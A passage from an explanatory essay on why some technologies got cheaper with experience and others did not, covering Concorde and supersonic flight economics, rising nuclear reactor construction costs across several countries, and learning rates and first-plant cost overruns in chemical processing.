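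Concorde's manufacturers forecast sales of 350 aircraft, and airlines took out options on up to 100. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and most other airlines followed. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, six for development and 14 for airline service, and British Airways and Air France ended up with seven each. Spread over those 14, the programme cost roughly £0.9 billion to £1.2 billion per aircraft in 2025 money. Spread over the forecast 350, it would have cost £34 million to £48 million per aircraft.

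The American government chose a larger and faster design and agreed to pay 75% of the development cost. Boeing won the contract with the 2707, which was to carry 250 to 300 passengers at nearly Mach 3. Airlines doubted its economics from the start, and campaigners objected to its noise and its possible effect on the ozone layer. Congress cut off funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

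The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, before Concorde. One broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Soviet airline Aeroflot began carrying mail and freight in the Tu-144 in December 1975, and passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in November 1977. In May 1978 an improved version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed. Aeroflot ended passenger service soon afterward, after 55 flights.

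An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a thunder-like crack, called a sonic boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, traces it to a public backlash against test flights in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers at the time could not say how much sonic boom noise people would tolerate, so the agency limited speed instead of noise.

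Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976 and reached New York in late 1977. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel after the September 11 attacks. Maintenance had become expensive, and Airbus, which had taken over support for the aircraft, wanted to end it. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

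### Why flying faster than sound takes so much fuel

A moving aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. If the aircraft flies slower than that, the disturbance travels ahead of it, so the air starts to part before the aircraft arrives. If it flies faster, the disturbances pile up into shock waves. Making shock waves takes energy, which the engines must supply by overcoming an extra resistance called wave drag.

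For the most streamlined body of length l and volume v, wave drag is proportional to v²/l⁴. Doubling the volume at the same length quadruples the drag, so designers make supersonic aircraft long and thin. Concorde's cabin was four seats wide, while the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, could seat ten across.

In level flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and the engines' thrust equals the drag. The thrust needed is therefore the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. If the engines burn c kilograms of fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust, an aircraft that weighs W at the start of its cruise and flies a distance R at speed V burns

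F = W (1 - e^(-R/K)), where K = V × (L/D) / c

K is a distance, and a larger K means less fuel. The table uses round values for Concorde and an early 747 on a 5,500-kilometre flight, about the distance from London to New York.

| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V | 2,150 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust, c | 1.2 | 0.62 |
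| K | 12,700 km | 24,700 km |
| Weight at start of cruise | 180 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Fuel burned | 63 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Seats | 100 | 370 |
| Fuel per seat | 630 kg | 160 kg |

Concorde burned about as much fuel as a 747, which had nearly four times as many seats. Concorde had 2.4 times as much drag per tonne and weighed 1.8 tonnes per seat against the 747's 0.8, with fuel making up some of the extra weight. These disadvantages outweighed its more efficient engines, which did about 23% more useful work per kilogram of fuel (V/c, or speed divided by thrust-specific fuel consumption).

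The formula leaves out take-off and the climb to supersonic speed, when Concorde burned extra fuel in its exhaust for more thrust, so the real gap was probably a little wider. At its maximum of 128 seats, Concorde would have used about three times as much fuel per seat as the 747.

### Which cause would have been enough

Rising fuel prices, the usual explanation, can't have caused the withdrawals that mattered most, because Pan Am and TWA pulled out nine months before the 1973 oil crisis began. Prices did rise sharply afterward. American airlines paid roughly 12 cents a gallon for jet fuel before the crisis and around 90 cents in 1980. Concorde's extra 470 kg of fuel per seat is about 155 gallons, so its extra fuel cost on a London to New York flight grew from under $20 a seat to about $140.

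Fuel was also a small part of what Concorde's passengers paid. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Jet fuel cost about 60 cents a gallon, so the extra fuel Concorde burned cost about $190 per seat for the round trip. That was 2% of the Concorde fare but perhaps 70% of the cheapest one. Fuel costs alone could have kept supersonic flight out of the mass market, but they didn't prevent an airline from selling seats to the rich.

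The ban on overland flight closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The FAA had proposed it in 1970, before airlines gave up their options on Concorde, so it may have influenced them. But the ban left the Atlantic open, and no other airline bought Concordes to fly there. The Tu-144 flew mostly over land and also failed, though it was too poor an aircraft to show much about the ban's effect. Its early engines burned about 50% more fuel per unit of thrust than Concorde's. Jalopnik's *Trump Lifts 52-Year Ban On Supersonic Flights With Executive Order* says the ban protected American manufacturers from Concorde. The FAA gives only noise as the reason, and the American rival had already been cancelled, although makers of ordinary jets may have benefited.

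Airport noise mattered less, at least for Concorde. New York kept the aircraft out until late 1977, but in 1978 the FAA exempted existing Concordes from the take-off and landing noise limits it set for other supersonic aircraft. Any successor would have had to be much quieter.

Few passengers would pay what airlines had to charge for supersonic speed. Concorde saved about seven hours on a return trip across the Atlantic. In 1997, each hour saved cost about $1,100 compared with flying on the cheapest ticket. Most Concorde passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid a much smaller premium, but there were not enough of them to fill hundreds of aircraft.

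Boeing tested the demand for speed again in 2001 with a proposed airliner, the Sonic Cruiser, that would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, about 15% faster than a 747, without a sonic boom. Airlines generally preferred lower running costs, so Boeing dropped the idea in December 2002 and designed the 787, which flies at Mach 0.85, hardly faster than the jets of the 1960s. Over the same decades, engineers improved airliners in ways that most passengers would pay for. New airliners' fuel use per seat-kilometre roughly halved, and what passengers pay per kilometre, after inflation, fell by more than half in the United States. Boeing sold 1,574 of the 747, which Pan Am had wanted in order to cut its cost per seat by 30%.

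Too few Concordes were built for their makers to learn much from the work. On the 80% curve that aircraft makers used in the Second World War, the fourteenth aircraft costs 43% as much as the first and the 350th costs 15%. A run of 350 might therefore have cut the cost of building a Concorde by almost two-thirds from its level when production stopped. The small number built cannot show a cost trend in either direction, so Concorde is not a case of negative learning.

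Cheaper aircraft would probably not have been enough, though. British Airways and Air France got the last unsold Concordes for token sums, yet no third airline built a fleet. Production experience also does not reduce wave drag, so better fuel economy required a new design. The manufacturers had one in mind, a quieter Concorde B with more range, but no orders to justify building it. A larger fleet would still have helped by spreading the cost of spare parts and specialist maintenance over more aircraft.

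Of these causes, the small market comes closest to being enough on its own to stop supersonic passenger flight. Airlines were already losing interest before 1973, while fuel was still cheap and the ban was not yet in force. But the market was small largely because the physics made each seat expensive, and the lack of buyers kept the production run short. The ban's effect is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what a supersonic airliner would earn on long overland routes in a rich country.

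### The proposed repeal, the X-59 and Boom

American policy began to change in June 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* called supersonic flight "commercially viable" and gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the overland ban. The FAA announced its proposed replacement on 30 June 2026, about seven months after that deadline. A second rule will cover noise during take-off, landing and supersonic cruise. In July the FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gave mid-2027 as the target for finalising both rules. Congress was also considering a bill on overland flight, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

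Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the limit. The operator would have to show that it could stay within the limit, and then follow any conditions the FAA set.

The FAA expects the first operators to comply using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, so a shock wave descending from the cold upper atmosphere bends upwards as it reaches warmer air. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the shock wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company developing an airliner, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

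Mach cutoff works only a little above the speed of sound. Sound travels at about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude and 1,225 km/h near the ground, so in still air the limit is roughly Mach 1.15. At that speed, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would spend about 3.3 hours in the air instead of 4.4. Boom says the right weather would allow up to Mach 1.3 and save up to 90 minutes. Either way, passengers would save much less time than Concorde passengers did over the Atlantic, and the aircraft would still have to be built for supersonic flight.

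NASA is working on a different solution, an aircraft whose shape keeps its shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a soft thump. Its X-59 research aircraft first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1 (Wall, 2026, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*). A week later it reached its target speed and altitude (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). As of mid-June, NASA had yet to begin the planned flights over American communities to find out how people react to the thump. The proposed rule would bar such an aircraft from ordinary service if its thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA says regulators need more research first, and it doesn't expect an international standard for quiet booms before 2031.

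The X-59 carries one pilot and no passengers, so it can show whether people will tolerate the noise but not whether an airline could make money. The closest thing to a commercial test is Boom's planned airliner, Overture. Boom says it will carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over water and let airlines profit at fares similar to today's business class. *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026) gives a flight time of 3 hours 40 minutes between New York and London.

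The business-class comparison is reasonable because a flat-bed seat takes up the floor space of perhaps three or four economy seats, so an airline burns several times as much fuel for a business passenger as for an economy one. A supersonic aircraft with Concorde's fuel use per seat would burn roughly as much per passenger as business class does. But business passengers can sleep on an ordinary overnight flight, and Boom's cost figures are still targets because it has yet to fly the airliner or its engine.

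United and American had placed orders for Overture before the executive order, while the ban was still in force, which suggests that they saw a use for it over the oceans. Such orders commit airlines only loosely, as Concorde's options did. The FAA could not estimate what it would cost airlines to keep booms off the ground. The only saving it calculated was $2.4 million in paperwork over five years, and it did not expect this rule alone to lead any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner.

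The record under the ban is just as hard to interpret. In 53 years the FAA issued only four special permits to exceed Mach 1, to Scaled Composites, Gulfstream, Boom and Hermeus. That could mean that few companies wanted to build supersonic aircraft, or that the ban discouraged them. If Overture succeeds, its newer engines and materials may be as much the reason as the change in the law. If it fails, supporters of repeal can point out that it could not fly at full speed over land. A better test of the ban would need an airliner that could cross a continent at close to Mach 2 within the legal noise limit, and no company has one ready to sell.

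## Nuclear power

Concorde's makers built too few aircraft to show whether experience would have lowered the cost. Utilities have ordered hundreds of nuclear reactors, and in most countries with large programmes, later reactors cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how general this pattern, called negative learning, is. They also disagree about whether building reactors made later ones more expensive or costs rose for other reasons over the same period.

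A nuclear plant boils water with the heat from splitting uranium atoms and uses the steam to generate electricity. Its fuel is cheap. *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) reports that construction accounts for 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so most debate about nuclear costs is about the cost of construction per kilowatt of capacity. Analysts often use the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night. It excludes the interest that builds up during construction, which the total cost includes.

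### Rising costs in the United States and France

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) compares the busbar costs of 99 American reactors with forecasts for new ones. Busbar cost is the average cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, interest, fuel and operation. Koomey and Hultman argue that a forecast far from the historical median needs more justification than one close to it.

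In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's 2010-price figures, the overnight construction cost rose from about €600 per kilowatt at Turkey Point 3, finished in 1972, to €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989, a 14-fold increase. Costs also varied widely among reactors finished in the same year. Of those finished in 1986, one cost about €2,000 per kilowatt and another €6,250.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) fitted Wright's law to the overnight costs of 107 American plants and got a learning rate of -115%, so costs rose about 2.15-fold with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. An average over many kinds of reactor could hide falling costs within each kind, so they also examined separately the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

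France had much better conditions for learning. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered 58 reactors in a few standard series, managed the construction itself and faced stable regulation. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that costs rose anyway, and called this "negative learning by doing".

EDF's yearly construction spending became public in 2000, but the cost of each reactor did not. Grubler's earlier report, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), estimates reactor costs by dividing each year's total among the reactors EDF was building, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak during construction and then falls. The estimated cost, including interest, was about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, all at 1998 prices. This is a 3.5-fold rise,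 and the 24 combinations of assumptions he tested gave rises of between 3-fold and 4.2-fold.

| French series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Construction period | Average building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 months |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
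| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

France still kept costs far lower than the United States did. By Grubler's figures, the most expensive American reactor to enter service in 1989 cost $13,807 per kilowatt including interest, at 1994 prices, about six times as much as the last French series.

In 2012 France's national auditor, the Cour des Comptes, published construction costs for each pair of French reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. Costs rose 3.76% a year on the auditor's figures, compared with 8.97% on Grubler's, and the most expensive pair cost twice as much per kilowatt as the cheapest.

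Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, complained that the auditor's figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained the missing engineering costs from EDF and found that overnight costs rose 2.4-fold, from about €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000. French overnight costs therefore probably rose 2- to 2.5-fold. Grubler's 3.5-fold figure includes interest, but interest can explain only part of the difference.

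### Overnight cost and total cost

If a utility spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate r, then

total cost / overnight cost = (e^(rT) - 1) / (rT)

The table gives the percentage that interest adds to the overnight cost.

| Building time | 5% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 10 years | 30% | 72% |
| 15 years | 49% | 132% |

Two reactors with the same overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt can have different total costs. At 10% interest, a reactor that takes five years to build costs about $5,200 per kilowatt in total, and one that takes ten years costs about $6,900. If building times lengthen over the decades, total cost can rise while overnight cost stays flat.

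Interest also matters to the French dispute. The average building time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 months for the last. By the formula, this would turn a 2.4-fold rise in overnight cost into a rise in total cost of about 2.8-fold at 5% interest and about 3.2-fold at 10%. Grubler's best estimate was probably somewhat too high, but his conclusion that costs rose holds on any of these measures.

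Overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, is the better measure of whether builders became more efficient, because interest rates don't depend on their skill. Whether anyone will order another reactor depends more on total cost. But overnight cost misses some inefficiency, because poor design and management also lengthen construction, which adds interest.

### Seven countries and the Korean figures

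Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that researchers had generalised from two countries. They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power and employed two of the three authors, summarises the results in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose fastest in the United States, rose more mildly in many other countries, and fell continuously in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

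South Korea's overnight construction costs fell by half after its first reactor in 1971. The country imported large reactors without first building small demonstration ones, and developed its own design only later. A single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

Koomey and colleagues replied that the paper's charts contradicted its conclusion, because South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era. They also objected to including American reactors from the 1950s and 1960s, which make the early trend look better. Some of these were demonstration plants of a few tens of megawatts, and utilities bought others under fixed-price contracts. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) calculated learning rates for seven countries and found that costs fell rapidly until about 1970 and then rose rapidly. A supporter of nuclear power would conclude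 that something went wrong around 1970, but Koomey and colleagues consider the early fall in costs weak evidence about 1,000-megawatt reactors.

*Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, concentrated on interest and the Korean data. Lovering's team had reported that interest made up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor, adding about 85% to the overnight cost. Korea's nuclear utility had supplied the Korean costs privately, and nobody had audited them. The Lovering paper also gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 26 and 28 in different places, so some figures may have been estimates for unfinished plants. Recent Korean reactors cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, no less than many that other countries began in the 1970s.

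Gilbert and colleagues also cited their own data on 180 reactors, of which more than 97% went over budget. The median overrun was 65%. The average overrun was 117% for reactors, 71% for hydroelectric dams, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017, *Apples and oranges*) replied that the critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. They were right about this. If a utility budgets $2,000 per kilowatt for one reactor and spends $4,000, then budgets $1,500 for the next and spends $3,000, both reactors go 100% over budget although the second is cheaper. Overruns matter to investors but can't show whether costs rise with experience.

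Even after the reply, the main weakness remains that the strongest example of falling costs depends on a utility's own figures. Korean construction times are easier to check, and they support the claim that the country built efficiently. South Korean reactors took 4.9 years to build on average and American ones 9.3, according to International Atomic Energy Agency data. The seven-country study makes it hard to maintain that costs must rise everywhere at the American rate, but it gives much less reason to expect them to fall.

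### Why costs rose

Sahal's equivalence applies to rising costs as well as falling ones, so a negative learning rate doesn't show that building reactors makes them more expensive. The effect of experience is especially hard to separate from other causes in the French data, because later reactors were also larger and took longer to build.

In a 2015 journal article, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to separate the causes using 128 observations from France and the United States. They estimated cost and building time together, since each affects the other. To isolate the effect of building time on cost, they used expected growth in electricity demand, which changes how urgently a utility wants a plant but shouldn't directly change its construction cost.

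They found that costs fell with experience only when the same firm managed construction of the same reactor model. They estimated that a firm's second reactor of a given model cost 12.4% less than its first. Taken as an ordinary elasticity, their coefficient implies a smaller saving of about 8% per doubling of experience. A firm's experience with other models didn't lower costs and lengthened construction times.

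This is compatible with Eash-Gates and colleagues' finding that costs rose within every standard American design, because they plotted actual costs, while Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel adjusted for other influences. Suppose a firm saves 8% each time the number of reactors it has built doubles, and it builds eight over ten years. Learning alone would make the eighth 22% cheaper than the first. If stricter rules and falling productivity add 5% a year, the eighth costs about 27% more than the first. In the United States, different firms also managed construction of the same design, so fewer of them repeated their own work.

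**Safety rules.** American regulators added many requirements in the 1970s, some while plants were under construction. A 1988 account from the US Department of Energy's cost database, which Eash-Gates and colleagues quote, describes engineers changing designs to meet new rules and workers redoing finished work. Inspectors moved onto building sites, and companies had to document more of each step. But France had a stable regulatory system and costs still rose. Grubler thought safety contributed little to the French increase. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found some link, since reactors with better safety records had cost more to build.

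**Larger and less standard designs.** EDF increased the size of its reactors from 900 to 1,300 and then 1,500 megawatts, expecting larger ones to be cheaper per kilowatt. French manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the country's atomic energy commission wanted a French design to replace the one licensed from the American company Westinghouse. The resulting N4 reactors had a new design, so builders could use little of what they had learned on earlier reactors. Grubler considered these choices the main cause of the cost increase, and EDF made them without pressure from regulators or protesters.

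**Longer building times.** Delays add interest and leave workers and equipment idle. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's main estimate, a 10% longer building time raised the overnight cost, which excludes interest, by about 20%, or 11% in another version of their model. Building times were shorter when a country had fewer reactor models under construction at once. They estimate that the lower variety in the average French programme than in the average American one would make a French reactor about 17% faster to build, and so 18% to 30% cheaper.

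Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard American nuclear plant into 61 items and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Productivity also fell much more steeply than in construction generally. By the end of the period, workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials or because other crews were in the way.

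The same study found that the direct cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, had more than doubled by 2017. Most of the rise came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a design that cools the reactor without pumps or quick action by operators. The new design needed a free-standing steel shell about five times as thick as the old one. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30% of the whole rise to safety supervision interfering with work on site. That figure depends on their judgement about what caused each change, and the building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the plant's total.

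**Weak demand.** In 1973 a French government commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF had ordered too many reactors, and after 1981 it stretched out construction schedules, partly to keep its skilled workforce together. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found more generally that utilities built more slowly when they expected demand to grow slowly. These utilities had less reason to pay for faster construction.

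**Accidents.** In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that the accident lengthened later American building times by about 31%, with no clear effect in France. The American decline had already begun. According to Koomey and colleagues, utilities had by then cancelled 40% of the American projects that they would eventually cancel. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, still took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute.

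These causes made one another worse. Slow demand and new rules delayed construction. The delays added interest and gave regulators more time to change the rules, and the higher costs led to cancellations. With fewer orders, builders had less chance to repeat a design. The French and American histories suggest that repetition lowers costs by perhaps a tenth with each doubling of the number of reactors built, and that many things can outweigh that saving.

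### China

China has a growing electricity market, a central government that supports nuclear power and a programme large enough to test whether these conditions lower costs. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected public records of the country's overnight costs and found that they halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly flat since. From the 1960s to the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France.

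Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in costs mainly to replacing imported parts. In the 1990s China bought foreign reactors and used Chinese firms for construction and simpler components. From 2005 it made complex parts such as reactor cores, and built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher share of Chinese content cost less per kilowatt, though that share, experience and plant size all grew over time. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

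China's costs halved early, while it was still catching up with foreign suppliers. Its fleet has since grown from fewer than ten reactors to 58, more than two doublings. At a 20% learning rate, costs should have fallen by over a third, but they hardly changed. Newer Chinese reactors have more safety features, added after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, so flat costs may hide some improvement. China has shown that a country can build many reactors without costs rising, but not that reactors follow Wright's law.

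Nobody outside China has verified most of these costs, and exchange rates complicate comparisons with other countries. Western costs are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues' published chart showed an overnight cost of $4 per watt for France's newest reactor, which was meant as a lower bound. In a later correction, they noted that French auditors put it at more than $10 per watt in 2025.

Cheap credit widens China's advantage in total cost. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, cites low interest rates for state-owned developers, tax rebates and long-term contracts for their power. If a Chinese developer pays 3% and builds in five and a half years, interest adds about 9% to the overnight cost. If a Western one pays 8% and takes ten years, it adds about 53%. These rates are illustrative, but the gap shows how state support can keep a technology spreading even when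 its overnight cost doesn't fall.

China is still building nuclear plants quickly. Its investment in nuclear construction reached a record 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion) in 2025, up 10% from 2024, according to Caixin's *China's Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026). CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* gives China's target as 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The United States, which has the largest fleet, had 102.5 gigawatts in 2025.

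### Small reactors and data centres

Small modular reactors are an attempt to get the cost reductions from experience that large plants didn't. Manufacturers would make most of each reactor in a factory and ship the parts to the site, which would shorten construction there. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that published forecasts of learning rates for nuclear power range from 1% to 10%, with small reactors at the top of that range. These rates are assumptions, since companies haven't yet built a long series of one small design.

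Small reactors also start at a cost disadvantage. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated that, other things equal, a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt. Extrapolating to 300 megawatts, which is smaller than any reactor in their data, implies about twice the cost per kilowatt of an 1,100-megawatt plant. A manufacturer would need to build roughly 90 small reactors to make up the difference at a 10% learning rate, or about nine at 20%.

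Budgets for the first Western projects assume that costs will fall quickly as more reactors are built. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved construction of the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington. The budget was C$6.1 billion for the first reactor, C$1.6 billion for shared facilities and C$20.9 billion for the whole project. The other three reactors would therefore average C$4.4 billion each, which implies a learning rate of about 20%. That rate is twice the top of the usual forecasts and more than twice what the French and American data suggest.

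Technology companies have added to demand for nuclear power because their AI data centres need a lot of electricity at all hours. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. Restarting an old reactor adds electricity, but nobody learns how to build new reactors more cheaply from restarts or from contracts with plants that are already running.

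Orders for many copies of one design could lower the cost of reactors. In October 2024 Google agreed to buy power from several small reactors by the American company Kairos Power, totaling 500 megawatts by 2035. Amazon invested in another developer, X-energy, aiming for more than 5,000 megawatts by 2039. X-energy's reactor produces about 80 megawatts, so that would take over 60 reactors, which means doubling the number built about six times. Six doublings would cut the cost by 26% at a learning rate of 5% per doubling, and by 47% at 10%.

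Those reductions depend on the developers building the whole series. The same builder would also have to keep to one design, as EDF did for only its first 34 reactors. A technology company that can afford expensive power might pay for a design's first few reactors, which cost the most, when a utility wouldn't. But if data centres' demand for electricity grows more slowly than their owners expect, developers could face the same cancelled orders and stretched schedules as the utilities of the 1970s.

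## Chemical processes that did and did not get cheaper

Like nuclear plants, most chemical plants are large and expensive, and engineers adapt each one to its site. Yet most chemical products have become cheaper as companies made more of them. The industry also had one of the clearest stalls of the twentieth century, when American companies tried to make fuel from coal and oil shale in the 1980s.

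### Products that got cheaper

Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, used data on 37 chemical products to test whether prices fell because of the industry's cumulative output, its cumulative investment, the larger size of newer plants, or the passage of time. He found that prices fell with cumulative output and investment and not with calendar time. Economies of scale also lowered prices, but by much less.

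Sahal pointed out that learning and a time trend look alike when output grows steadily. Comparing many products partly solves this problem. If one product's output grows 5% a year and another's grows 20%, the second should get cheaper much faster under Wright's law, while both should get cheaper at the same rate under a common time trend. Reverse causation remains a problem. Lieberman also used price data, and he found that prices responded differently in markets with few sellers.

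Learning rates varied between products, and Lieberman linked the differences to research spending and to how capital-intensive production was. Hess's *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (1985) gives learning rates of 5% to 40% for oil refining and chemicals, with 20% to 30% typical.

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), a study of DuPont's rayon plants, the economist Samuel Hollander found that most of the fall in unit costs came from technical change, and that many small improvements to existing processes together saved more than the few large ones. This fits an experience curve well, since people who run a plant every day are likely to notice small improvements they could make.

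But small improvements can also come from people who don't run the plant. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, a study of 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, found that costs fell most where the company had made a specific effort, particularly research on the production process. Production experience generally hadn't prompted or guided that research. Cumulative output still predicted falling costs, probably because the company spent its research money on products it expected to sell in large quantities.

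In 1989 Edward Merrow of RAND, an American research organisation, analysed more than 40 chemical processes and found learning rates averaging about 20%. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The Economics of Numbering-up a Chemical Process Enterprise*, give his formula for the progress ratio p, which is the percentage of its former level that cost falls to after each doubling:

p = 92.3 - 3.2n + 6.5 (if the plant handles solids) + 5 (if the product is a primary chemical) + 5 (if the product is a liquid)

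Here n is the number of steps in the process, and a primary chemical is a basic one such as sulphuric acid. A six-step process that turns one gas into another has a p of 73.1, or a learning rate of about 27%. If the process starts from a solid and makes a liquid, the rate drops to about 15%. When Weber and Snowden-Swan applied the formula to equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke, it gave a learning rate of 14%. The actual rate was 12% while installed capacity grew 30-fold. One close match is weak evidence for the formula, but other research also suggests that plants handling solids do worse.

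### What goes wrong in a first plant

The experience curve begins with the first commercial plant, and companies often badly misjudge what that plant will cost and produce. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) used confidential records on 44 North American plants from 34 companies for a RAND study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. The US Department of Energy paid for the study because it wanted to know what synthetic fuel plants would cost, and too few existed to study directly. Most of the 44 plants used some new technology. The companies helped to choose the plants, but RAND asked them not to pick any just because it had gone badly.

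Companies estimate a plant's cost several times, from the research stage until the engineering is complete. They usually assume these estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Merrow and colleagues compared 106 estimates with the final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in plant size.

| Estimate | Accuracy companies usually expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Range within one standard deviation |
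|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (during research) | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Class 1 | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Class 2 | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Class 3 | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Class 4 (engineering complete) | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

A typical plant cost about twice its earliest estimate. Inflation, regulation and bad luck, which companies often blamed, accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

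The rest depended mostly on how much the company knew when it made the estimate. Merrow and colleagues fitted this equation, in which R is the estimate divided by the final cost:

R = 1.122 - 0.00297N - 0.0213I - 0.0114S + 0.00111D - kP

N is the percentage of the plant's cost spent on technology nobody has used commercially. I is a rating from 0 to 5 of the trouble impurities caused during development. S is the number of process steps, and D is the completeness of the estimate's list of costs, on a scale from 0 to 100. P runs from 2, for a fully engineered plant on a site the company has studied, to 8, for a plant with no site and no engineering. The constant k is 0.040 for a process already proven at or near commercial scale and 0.064 for one still in research.

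Suppose a company plans a six-step plant with a proven process, no impurity problems, a D of 33 and a P of 4. R is 0.93, so the plant will cost about 8% more than the estimate. If instead half the cost is for new technology, impurities score 4, the process is still in research, and P is 7, then R falls to 0.41 and the plant will cost about 2.4 times the estimate.

Impurities matter so much because many plants send unused material back to the start of the process, and traces of them build up with each pass until they corrode the equipment. Engineers then have to add a unit to remove them or use a more expensive metal.

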